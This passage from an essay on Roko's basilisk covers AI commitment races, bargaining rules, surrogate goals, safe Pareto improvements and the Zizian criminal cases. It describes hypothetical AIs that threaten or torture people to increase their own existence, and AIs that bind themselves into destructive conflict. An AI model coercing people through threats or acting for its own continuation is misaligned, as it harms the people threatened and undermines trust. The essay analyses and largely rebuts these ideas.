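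A threat can also influence people other than its target. In the LessWrong post *Blackmail, continued*, a prosecutor threatens a group of people, some of whom follow UDT. If everyone were perfectly rational and could read everyone else's mind, the prosecutor would know that punishing the UDT agents would not change what the others did, and would leave those agents alone. But real people are not like that, so the prosecutor can frighten them by punishing those who refuse. *Blackmail, continued* concludes that even a perfect UDT agent must sometimes give in.

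There is also no agreed formal line between a threat and a hard bargain. According to one definition from LessWrong discussions, a plan to hurt someone who refuses a demand is a threat if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off than never having made the plan. Suppose a supermarket spends $1 investigating each supplier and knows none will charge less than $10. One supplier won't go below $10.50. The supermarket turns it down and tells everyone, though a replacement will cost at least $11, including the investigation. The supermarket has given up at least 50 cents to frighten other suppliers, so by this definition it has carried out a threat, though most people would call this driving a hard bargain.

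Now suppose a merchant will sell food to a starving family only at a ruinous price. If the family refuses, the merchant can sell the food to someone else, so by the same definition there is no threat. A commenter under *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* called this kind of sale extortion when the family is so poor that the seller ought to give the food away. This test fits ordinary moral opinion better, but nobody can program an agent to use it without first settling what people owe each other.

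Roko's AI is easier to classify because torturing people for past decisions would use resources and gain it nothing, which counts as carrying out a threat under the LessWrong definition. The unclear cases matter more to someone designing the kind of agent Yudkowsky recommended in 2010, one that ignores all threats and accepts all good bargains.

### The race to commit first

Even if a reputation for refusing deters threats, threateners might discourage refusals by becoming known for threatening regardless. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this could push AIs into binding themselves too early. He used "consequentialists" to mean agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of whether someone's past bad behaviour created the choice they face. He called them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give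 in without retaliating, and they give in to any credible threat unless they fear for their reputation.

In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer demands $1,000, and publishing the blackmail material would cost each side $1 million. The target can refuse to pay any blackmailer, or pay only those who would make the threat regardless of whether the target would pay.

| | Blackmailer threatens only people who would pay | Blackmailer threatens regardless |
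|---|---|---|
| Target refuses everyone | Nothing happens | Each loses $1 million |
| Target pays only those who threaten regardless | Nothing happens | Target loses $1,000, blackmailer gains $1,000 |

If the target refuses all blackmail, the blackmailer does best to threaten only people who would give in, so it leaves the target alone. But if the blackmailer makes threats regardless of how people will respond, the target does best to give in. Both results are stable because neither side can gain by changing only its own policy. Fiona's reasoning leads to the first result because she assumes that the blackmailer's policy depends on hers. A blackmailer could reason the same way about her and reach the second.

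The game of Chicken has the same structure. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses, but if neither swerves, they crash. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, but if both drivers do so at the same time, they crash.

Kokotajlo used "first" to mean having learned less about the other agent's commitments before making one's own, not being earlier in time. A consequentialist adapts to whatever it has learned, so each agent has a reason to commit before thinking carefully about the other, although both would be better off if they thought for longer. Adopting UDT amounts to making many commitments at once. Kokotajlo once resolved to reason this way from then on, and was later glad that he had not been able to bind himself.

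Agents could get into trouble even if they only wanted to protect themselves. In one scenario in *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

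The two standards can differ a lot. Suppose the AIs are dividing 100 units of some resource, of which A can use all 100 and B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 66⅔ and B 33⅓, which is two-thirds of the most each can use. If each AI believes in the standard that favours it, they claim 116⅔ units between them, and each regards the other as a bully.

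Kokotajlo described his claims as weakly held and was not certain that the problem was big. He considered the objection that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today, and replied that an AI could make a lifelong commitment simply by changing its code, which people can't do. He mentioned a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and imagined how badly this would have gone if she could have bound herself to do it.

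### Accepting an unfair offer five times in six

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents that behave like idiots when somebody presents them with a commitment. He used the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything. Suppose the second player thinks $5 each is fair, and the first demands $6. Yudkowsky would have the second player accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player can then expect slightly less than $5 on average (5/6 × $6), and would have done better to ask for $5.

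The same method works for larger demands. The second player divides the fair share, $5, by the amount demanded and accepts with a probability just below the result.

| Demand | Chance of acceptance, just under | Demander's average, just under | Responder's average, just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 (fair) | Always accepted | Exactly $5 | Exactly $5 |
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
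| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

This is less costly than always refusing, because the responder still gets something most of the time. It also doesn't matter who committed first, since the demander gains nothing by binding itself to a demand of $6.

In a game of Chicken where a fair result is worth 2 to each driver, a driver who never swerves gets 5 if the other swerves and −100 in a crash. If the other driver swerves 97% of the time, the stubborn driver averages 1.85, which is less than the fair result. Similarly, a victim of mechanical blackmail would need to refuse only one time in 1,000 to make the blackmail unprofitable. The blackmailer would then collect $1,000 in 999 cases and lose $1 million in the other, an average loss of $1.

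But occasional refusal deters a blackmailer only when it has a lot to lose by carrying out its threat, and Roko's AI would lose very little. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that a helper provides 1,000 units and each punishment uses 1. If nobody would help without the threat, people would have to refuse more than 1,000 times in 1,001 to make threatening unprofitable.

Yudkowsky's rule doesn't require the players to agree about what is fair, but it works poorly if their opinions are far apart. If the demander sincerely thinks it deserves $6, the deal fails slightly more than one time in six. If both players think they deserve $9, the responder considers $1 the demander's fair share, so it accepts a demand for $9 slightly less than one time in nine. On average, they destroy nearly $8.90 of the $10. An even split is an obvious standard for strangers dividing cash, but it is less obvious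 for A and B. If B used the rule, it would accept A's demand for 66⅔ units just under three-quarters of the time, and they would still fight the rest of the time.

The rule also works best when the demander knows that the responder uses it. A reader commented on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), a research plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which tries to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs. The reader argued that smart agents would simply follow a rule like Yudkowsky's. DiGiovanni replied that threatening somebody known to use the rule is irrational, but that a threatener may have committed to the threat earlier, when it expected the target to behave differently.

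A small calculation supports him. Suppose one responder in five is a pushover who accepts anything, the rest follow Yudkowsky's rule, and the demander can't tell them apart. Demanding $9 from everyone then brings in an average of about 0.2 × $9 + 0.8 × $5, or $5.80, which is more than the $5 from a fair demand. To deter this, the rule-followers would have to accept a $9 demand less than 44% of the time instead of just under 56%. They would need to know how many pushovers there were, and more of their own deals would fail.

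Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He said he had made little progress on the problem since 2009 and could not turn Yudkowsky's answer to one game into a general decision theory, even informally. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he did not know how to solve, and said he had been describing properties that a solution should have. Kokotajlo thought properly rational agents would probably cope with threats, but he was not confident that the AIs people actually build would be that rational.

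*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted on LessWrong in April 2025, gave a more confident answer (ASI is artificial superintelligence). It proposed that an agent could resist influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

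### Programs that read each other's code

One might hope that agents could avoid these problems if they could read each other's minds. Game theorists have studied an extreme version, in which players write computer programs to play for them and each program can read the other's code. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* describes how Tennenholtz used this idea in 2004 to get cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

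With the payoffs used earlier, two players who submit such programs get $10 each. A player who submits anything else gets at most $1, because the other player's program then defects. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium. The players do not need to trust each other or follow any unusual decision theory.

Unfortunately, the same method can support very unequal results. Suppose both players submit programs that recognise each other and use a shared random number. In 88% of cases, the first program defects while the second cooperates, and in the other 12% both cooperate. Each program defects against any other opponent. The first player averages $14.40 and the second $1.20. The second player is exploited, but would get at most $1 with any other program, so this is also an equilibrium.

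Results of this kind are called folk theorems. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, summarise a series of them beginning with Tennenholtz's. Players who can make suitable commitments can reach any feasible set of average payoffs in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what they could guarantee for themselves, which is $1 in this prisoner's dilemma. The fair result and the exploitative one are therefore both possible, and the theorems do not determine which the players will choose.

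The second player would prefer to submit the program that insists on $10 each. If the first player expected that, the best reply would be to submit the same program. But if the second player expects the first to insist on $14.40, the best reply is to accept $1.20. The players can see each other's commitments by reading the code, but they still have to decide which commitments to make. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast episode, Oesterheld discusses programs that simulate each other instead of demanding an exact copy. An exact-copy test fails if the other program differs by a single character, so simulation could make cooperation less fragile. The players would still have to choose among many equilibria.

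### Making failed threats less harmful

Some researchers have looked for ways to make threats less destructive without first settling who should give in. One idea is to give an AI a surrogate goal. Suppose Alice threatens to wreck an AI's computers unless it pays her. Its owners could have designed it to care just as much about preventing something harmless, such as the deletion of a meaningless file. Alice can then threaten to delete the file instead and get the same response. If the AI refuses and she carries out her threat, the computers are not damaged.

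This only works if Alice believes the AI cares about the file. She would also have to prefer the harmless threat, which she might if it was easier to carry out. She has no reason to object to the arrangement, whereas an AI that committed never to give in would take away her chance of getting the money. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), researchers tried to make agents built on language models respond to surrogate threats as they would to ordinary ones.

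Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on Chicken. Player 2 has an extra option, to concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Without an agreement, Player 2 would never concede, because swerving is always better. But the players can sign a binding agreement to write "Dare" or "Swerve" on paper, reveal their answers at the same time and then act as the agreement specifies.

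| What they choose | Payoffs without the agreement (Player 1, Player 2) | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only Player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only Player 1 writes "Dare", Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays back 3, so Player 1 ends up with 5 and Player 2 with 3. If both write "Dare", they draw lots. They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which gives each an average of −2.

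Every payoff under the agreement is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so a player who would have done best by daring in the original game still does best by writing "Dare", whatever that player expects the other to do. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that people will play the two games the same way, in which case both players should sign the agreement even if each is convinced that the other will back down. A bully who would have won 5 still wins 5, but the loser gets 3 instead of 1, and a clash is much less harmful.

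Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied improvements based on commitments that the parties can check afterwards. They found efficient methods for some cases but showed that in others it is computationally hard even to decide whether an improvement exists. Their 2026 work also lets players pay each other, destroy some of their own gains, and make contracts with outside parties. With outside contracts, some improvement exists in almost any game where one side's gain is not always the other's loss. In experiments on randomly generated games, the new methods, especially payments, found improvements much more often than earlier methods did.

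These agreements could also encourage greed. A driver who knows that a crash will be milder may dare more often. DiGiovanni acknowledges that agents might raise their demands because they expect a safe Pareto improvement to soften any conflict. Their opponents would then refuse to take part unless they could tell that the agents had not raised their demands for this reason. Exactly what that requires is still an open question.

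Another danger is that AIs might make commitments too early, before they can use these methods. In one of the examples in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before learning that the other has done the same. A reader asked why sufficiently capable AIs wouldn't work this out themselves. DiGiovanni thinks they probably will, but that people or early AIs might rule out these methods by mistake. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes plans to test whether current models make such mistakes ("SPI" stands for safe Pareto improvement).

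None of this would have helped Roko's donors, who could not sign an agreement with an AI that did not exist. Most people also cannot make themselves fear having a file deleted as much as they fear torture.

### Could the basilisk work on frightened people?

In the LessWrong post *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*, Horosphere argues that a threat might succeed without ideal agents. Horosphere drops Roko's assumption that the AI is based on CEV and imagines one that only wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can. Many people remain afraid of the basilisk after reading the arguments against it, and some of them may help to build an AI out of fear. If so, Horosphere argues, a policy of punishing people who refuse to help would let the AI exist in more worlds, so it would have a reason to adopt that policy. Horosphere concludes that somebody who already understands the threat and can't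 rule it out should help to speed up AI.

The argument confuses whether a threat can frighten people into changing their behaviour with whether an AI would gain anything by carrying it out. The distress reported in 2010 makes the first believable, but the second does not follow, since a bluff can frighten people just as well. In the discussion of commitment races, Dai observed that many people give in to empty threats, and he gave hell as an example.

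Yudkowsky objected that nobody knows a future AI well enough for it to blackmail them. Horosphere answers that people don't need to understand the whole AI, only the short argument for punishing those who refuse, which a human can follow. Horosphere concedes that an AI might think through this argument in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignore the result, but replies that if the AI can reasonably ignore the argument, the human was mistaken to find it convincing. That is true, but humans often make such mistakes, so the AI could still bluff.

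The post also treats the lack of one decisive objection as a reason to take the threat seriously. But Roko's argument fails if any one of the serious objections is correct. If there were five independent objections, each with an even chance of being right, the argument would have only a 1 in 32 chance of surviving them all. Horosphere would still say that a small chance of terrible torture is enough to justify obedience. That is Pascal's wager again, and the same reply about rival AIs applies.

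Frightened people also might not do what the AI wanted, and Roko himself had wanted to stop it. Horosphere says that some people are trying to appease the basilisk, and that the post could even be seen as an attempt to do so. In another reply, Horosphere says, "even if I could contribute to alignment, I wouldn’t because of the basilisk." Alignment is the work of making AIs pursue the goals people intend. If fear keeps capable people out of that field, it could make a dangerous AI more likely, even if no AI would ever carry out the threat.

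## The idea in public life, 2015 to 2026

In 2015, the year LessWrong announced the end of its ban, the Canadian musician Grimes included a character called "Rococo Basilisk" in the video for her song "Flesh Without Blood". The name is a pun on Roko and rococo, an ornate 18th-century style. Grimes described the character as a sort of Marie Antoinette whom an AI would torture for eternity. Roko's 2010 post had mentioned Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. In 2018 Musk thought of the same pun, looked it up online and found that Grimes had already used it. He wrote to her, and they became a couple.

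Journalists who covered the romance had to explain the joke. In The Conversation, Sophie Ward wrote that people who helped the AI would make themselves obsolete, while people who didn't might suffer forever. She added that torturing those who "opposed or resisted its creation" would deter insurrection. Roko had been thinking mainly of people who supported the cause but kept some of their money, and the injustice of punishing them troubled him. Ward's version, in which a tyrant suppresses dissent, is easier to understand but leaves out that injustice.

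Later that year, the press release for Grimes's song "We Appreciate Power" promised that future AI overlords would see that listeners had supported them and be "less likely to delete your offspring". If this was a joke about the basilisk, it reversed Roko's idea that people endangered themselves by learning about the AI, since just hearing the song could win its favour. A play called *Roko's Basilisk* also ran at a festival in Washington, D.C., in 2018, and a 2025 episode of the television series *Black Mirror* refers to the idea.

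### Beth Singler and implicit religion

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied the basilisk while she was at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion. In *Don't read this post*, Singler (2016) announced that a conference had accepted her paper on it, and joked that readers would understand the title once they read the abstract. The finished article, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, came out in 2018 in a special issue on AI and religion that she edited for the journal *Implicit Religion*.

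The scholar Edward Bailey developed the idea of implicit religion to describe commitments that take a religious form, though the people who hold them may not think of them as religious. Lifelong devotion to a football club might be an example. Singler applies the term to the expectation that the singularity will be a being with agency. She considers this significant because the people who expect it set out to perfect human rationality and derided religion. In *Redux*, a Last Word on Nothing blog post about the basilisk's resemblance to Pascal's wager, she finds it interesting that an "explicitly secular community" should borrow from religion.

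Her bibliography consists mostly of public documents, including RationalWiki's copy of Roko's post, a screenshot of Yudkowsky's angry reply, two of his comments from 2014, the LessWrong wiki and Auerbach's Slate article. She also cites two 2015 threads from a Reddit forum devoted to the basilisk and a blog post by Chris Hallquist, who used the basilisk to criticise LessWrong. For comparison, she cites scholarship on religion and technology, such as Robert Geraci's book *Apocalyptic AI*.

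These texts are good evidence of how people wrote about the basilisk. Roko's AI judges people by what they did before it existed, punishes them for what they failed to do, and expects them to give up their wealth. Readers understandably thought of a god, and Singler's approach helps explain why journalists and hostile bloggers keep making the comparison.

But public documents can't show how many people believed in the threat, because people who write about an idea aren't a fair sample of those who have heard of it. Some of Singler's sources were trying to refute the argument. One of the Reddit threads is titled "Slaying the Basilisk with Sitizens Mirror", and in the other the poster promises to reveal the argument's flaw. The 2016 survey, which is not in her bibliography, is better evidence on this point.

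Singler opened her 2016 abstract with Yudkowsky's deletion notice, including its claim of "actual psychological damage". The abstract of the published article refers to "uproar and anxiety" on the forum. The protests in the July 2010 open thread confirm the uproar, but there is much less evidence of anxiety at the time.

The religious reading also fits some parts of the argument better than others. Roko used "singularity" for an event, and the being in his argument was the singleton that would come after it. This AI wants donations, not worship or faith, and it threatens people only because the threat might bring in more money. Roko also proposed replacing it with an AI that couldn't punish its supporters, and believers don't usually try to replace their god. Even if the argument has a religious form, that doesn't make it wrong. Refuting it still requires showing that the AI would have no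 reason to carry out the threat.

### The Zizians

The best-documented believer in a threat like the basilisk is Ziz LaSota, a blogger who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016. Christopher Beam, quoting her blog in The New York Times in July 2025, reported that she had come to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her for as long as the universe lasted.

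LaSota feared that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would punish her for trying to reduce existential risk at all, which is almost the reverse of what Roko described. His AI was friendly and would punish people for doing too little to reduce it. Nobody could satisfy both, because giving in to Roko's AI meant donating everything to reduce the risk, and giving in to the coalition meant no longer working on it.

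Her version is closer to the general danger that Yudkowsky had in mind in 2010, when he warned about "distant blackmailers" and expected a Friendly AI to protect people from them. It also avoids one objection to Roko's argument, because nobody expects unfriendly AIs to share the human dislike of torture. But the objection about bluffing still applies. LaSota could not inspect the AIs in the coalition, so they could benefit from her fear without torturing anyone. They would also have to cooperate with one another, which Roko's single AI didn't need to do.

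LaSota matters to the public history of the basilisk because investigators later connected the people around her, whom outsiders call Zizians, with six deaths. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* describes them as young computer scientists who appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. In 2022 one member died during an attack on a landlord in California, and the parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, were shot dead in Pennsylvania. The landlord was killed in January 2025. Three days later David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member of the group, died in a shootout in Vermont.

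Most of the authorities' claims about these deaths are still allegations. By February 2026 seven members were in jail in three states, and none of their cases had gone to trial. Two are charged over the 2022 attack on the landlord, and another is charged with killing him. Police have treated Zajko as a person of interest in her parents' deaths, which is not a criminal charge.

Prosecutors accuse Teresa Youngblut of killing Maland. She has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty if convicted. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reports that on 28 September Judge Christina Reiss held the first hearing in more than a year. Reiss told the lawyers she would now supervise the sharing of evidence, and set the next hearing for 23 November.

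The two sides also disagree about what led to the shooting. Officers had said they stopped Youngblut and Bauckholt for an immigration check because a database wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired. In a motion described in NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026), Youngblut's lawyer replied that agents already knew the visa was valid. He wrote that more than half an hour into the stop, they decided to remove the pair from the car by force on suspicion of "alien smuggling", and the shooting began after that. In court records, Youngblut is accused of opening fire without warning.

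LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank face state charges in Maryland over LSD, guns, trespassing and hindering a police officer. The court postponed their trial from February to June 2026 after Zajko dismissed her lawyer. LaSota also faces federal charges of being an armed fugitive, according to The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial*. None of LaSota's charges here is for killing anyone. Fenton (2026) reported on 12 November, in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, that LaSota would represent herself in the federal gun case.

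Some journalists put the basilisk at the centre of the story. Editors at the technology site Futurism tagged their coverage *Roko's basilisk* and, in headlines, called LaSota the alleged leader of a "Roko's Basilisk Murder Cult". LaSota's blog shows that she once took a related threat seriously, but not that the threat led anyone to violence or that the people accused of the killings shared her fear. A reader of the coverage could still easily conclude that the group killed people to please or appease a future AI.

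The Nation (2025) offered a broader explanation, linking the alleged murders to the group's belief that AI could annihilate humanity. Its reporter found that this belief remained constant while the group's justifications shifted between anarchism, libertarianism and veganism, and quoted a critic who said that anything can seem reasonable if "the stakes are literally all of sentient life". This explanation concerns fear of extinction, which many people have without ever worrying about blackmail by an AI.

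Anna Salamon, whose estimate of lives saved per dollar had circulated among SIAI's supporters, also looked beyond the basilisk, telling The New York Times that expecting AI either to solve every problem or to kill everybody already went some way towards "doomsday cult dynamics". That may help explain how a group could become extreme, but it doesn't explain why a particular person would kill a landlord or shoot at a border agent. Prosecutors and defendants have suggested more ordinary motives. In court filings quoted by The Independent, Zajko complains of lying police, jailhouse informers and a plot to frame Youngblut.

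Evan Ratliff, who spent years reporting on the Zizians for Wired, used "basilisk" in another sense. In a passage quoted in Longreads' *The Delirious, Violent, Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (2025), he writes that the story itself began to seem like "some kind of basilisk", because anyone who examined it became trapped in its world. His usage involves dangerous knowledge but no AI, much like Langford's lethal pattern from 1988.

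### The basilisk in the press of 2026

By 2026 writers were using the basilisk mainly to explain the people who build AI. In July the Croatian daily 24sata ran a lurid account that told readers they had become targets by reading it, and ended with a note that its makers had used AI. The same month, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), a post on the blog West Coast Stat Views, discussed a critique of the idea by Carl Brown of Internet of Bugs. On 9 September Albert Burneko wrote about the AI industry in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026). In November the news aggregator HeadTopics summarized a Spanish-language article in *Basilisco de Roku*, which presented the basilisk as a vision that unites AI leaders.

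The versions differ from Roko's, and from each other, in several ways.

| Account | Who takes the idea seriously | The AI | Whom it punishes | What people are supposed to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roko, July 2010 | One person, who had nightmares | Benevolent, based on CEV | Potential donors who knew of the risk and gave less than everything | Build a different AI |
| 24sata | Some forum members in 2010, but few experts now | Benevolent and all-powerful | Anyone who knew and did less than everything possible | Devote their lives to it |
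| West Coast Stat Views | "True Believers" | Like a vengeful god | Those who don't work hard enough, or who anger it | Build it as fast as possible |
| Defector | Popular with rationalists, futurists, effective altruists and people in technology | Sentient and omnipotent | Those who foresaw it and opposed it or refused to help | Help to build it |
| HeadTopics | AI leaders, whose beliefs it reflects | Superintelligent | Those who knew and didn't help | Help to build it |

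Burneko calls the basilisk "popular among a certain set" and says these people control a critical share of the world economy. But a thought experiment can be popular with people who think it is wrong, and in the 2016 survey, most of those who judged the argument rejected it. HeadTopics names two rich men, Peter Thiel and Larry Page, but only as supporters of replacing the human body with a computer. Its summary also undermines its headline by describing an industry divided between people who want to speed AI up, people who fear human extinction and many others. Auerbach had made a similar suggestion about influential believers in Slate in 2014, and these later accounts don't identify one in the AI industry either.

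Auerbach's exaggeration about the victims was still circulating. Brown quoted his sentence about several users' breakdowns, and West Coast Stat Views reprinted it. The blogger then asked what had "terrorized all these True Believers". One person's nightmares in 2010 had become several breakdowns in 2014 and a terrified group of believers by 2026. Brown was more careful than the blogger, acknowledging that the basilisk has many versions and that some people who worry about AI reject all of them. But he thought the story still showed how much power they believe a superintelligence would have. That is a fair use of the story, since even members who rejected the threat often took such an AI for granted.

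24sata comes closest to Roko's description of the AI. Its well-meaning AI wants to improve everyone's life and demands total effort, as Roko's demanded all of a donor's disposable income. But 24sata also declares that the threat is "real because it is logically unavoidable", while Roko wrote only that the AI "may have" committed itself to punishing people.

Later, the same account reports that most AI researchers and LessWrong members consider the idea logically fragile and almost self-defeating. The threat can't be both fragile and logically unavoidable. The account then gives wasted resources as the strongest objection, although a superintelligence might need very few resources to punish people. It ends by welcoming readers to the club, but it would have reassured them more by explaining that the AI could frighten them without punishing anyone.

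Burneko used the basilisk to criticize how people in the AI industry talk about its dangers. Two engineers at the AI company Anthropic had just said publicly that AI might kill everyone, and one of them put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Burneko observed that most people in the industry who say such things go on building AI, though one of these two, Jacob Coxon, had resigned. He concluded that they want the public to accept AI as inevitable and argue about how to develop it instead of whether to. He thought the basilisk worked the same way, by getting people to treat an imagined future as fixed and adapt to it now, when they could decide together not to allow it.

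Burneko's evidence about motives is weak. An engineer might keep working because they think somebody else would otherwise build the same system less carefully. But this engineer also assumes that somebody will build it, so Burneko's complaint about inevitability would still partly apply.

Burneko's criticism has much less force against Roko. The AI in Roko's argument threatens people to improve its chances of existing, so people must be able to affect those chances. If its arrival were certain and nobody could change the date, donations would gain it nothing and it would have no reason to threaten anyone. The criticism fits Horosphere's later version better, because that version ends by telling people to help. Roko wanted the AI's designers to choose a different plan. Burneko, who wants people to be able to refuse a technology that might kill them, was arguing for much the same freedom to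 choose.
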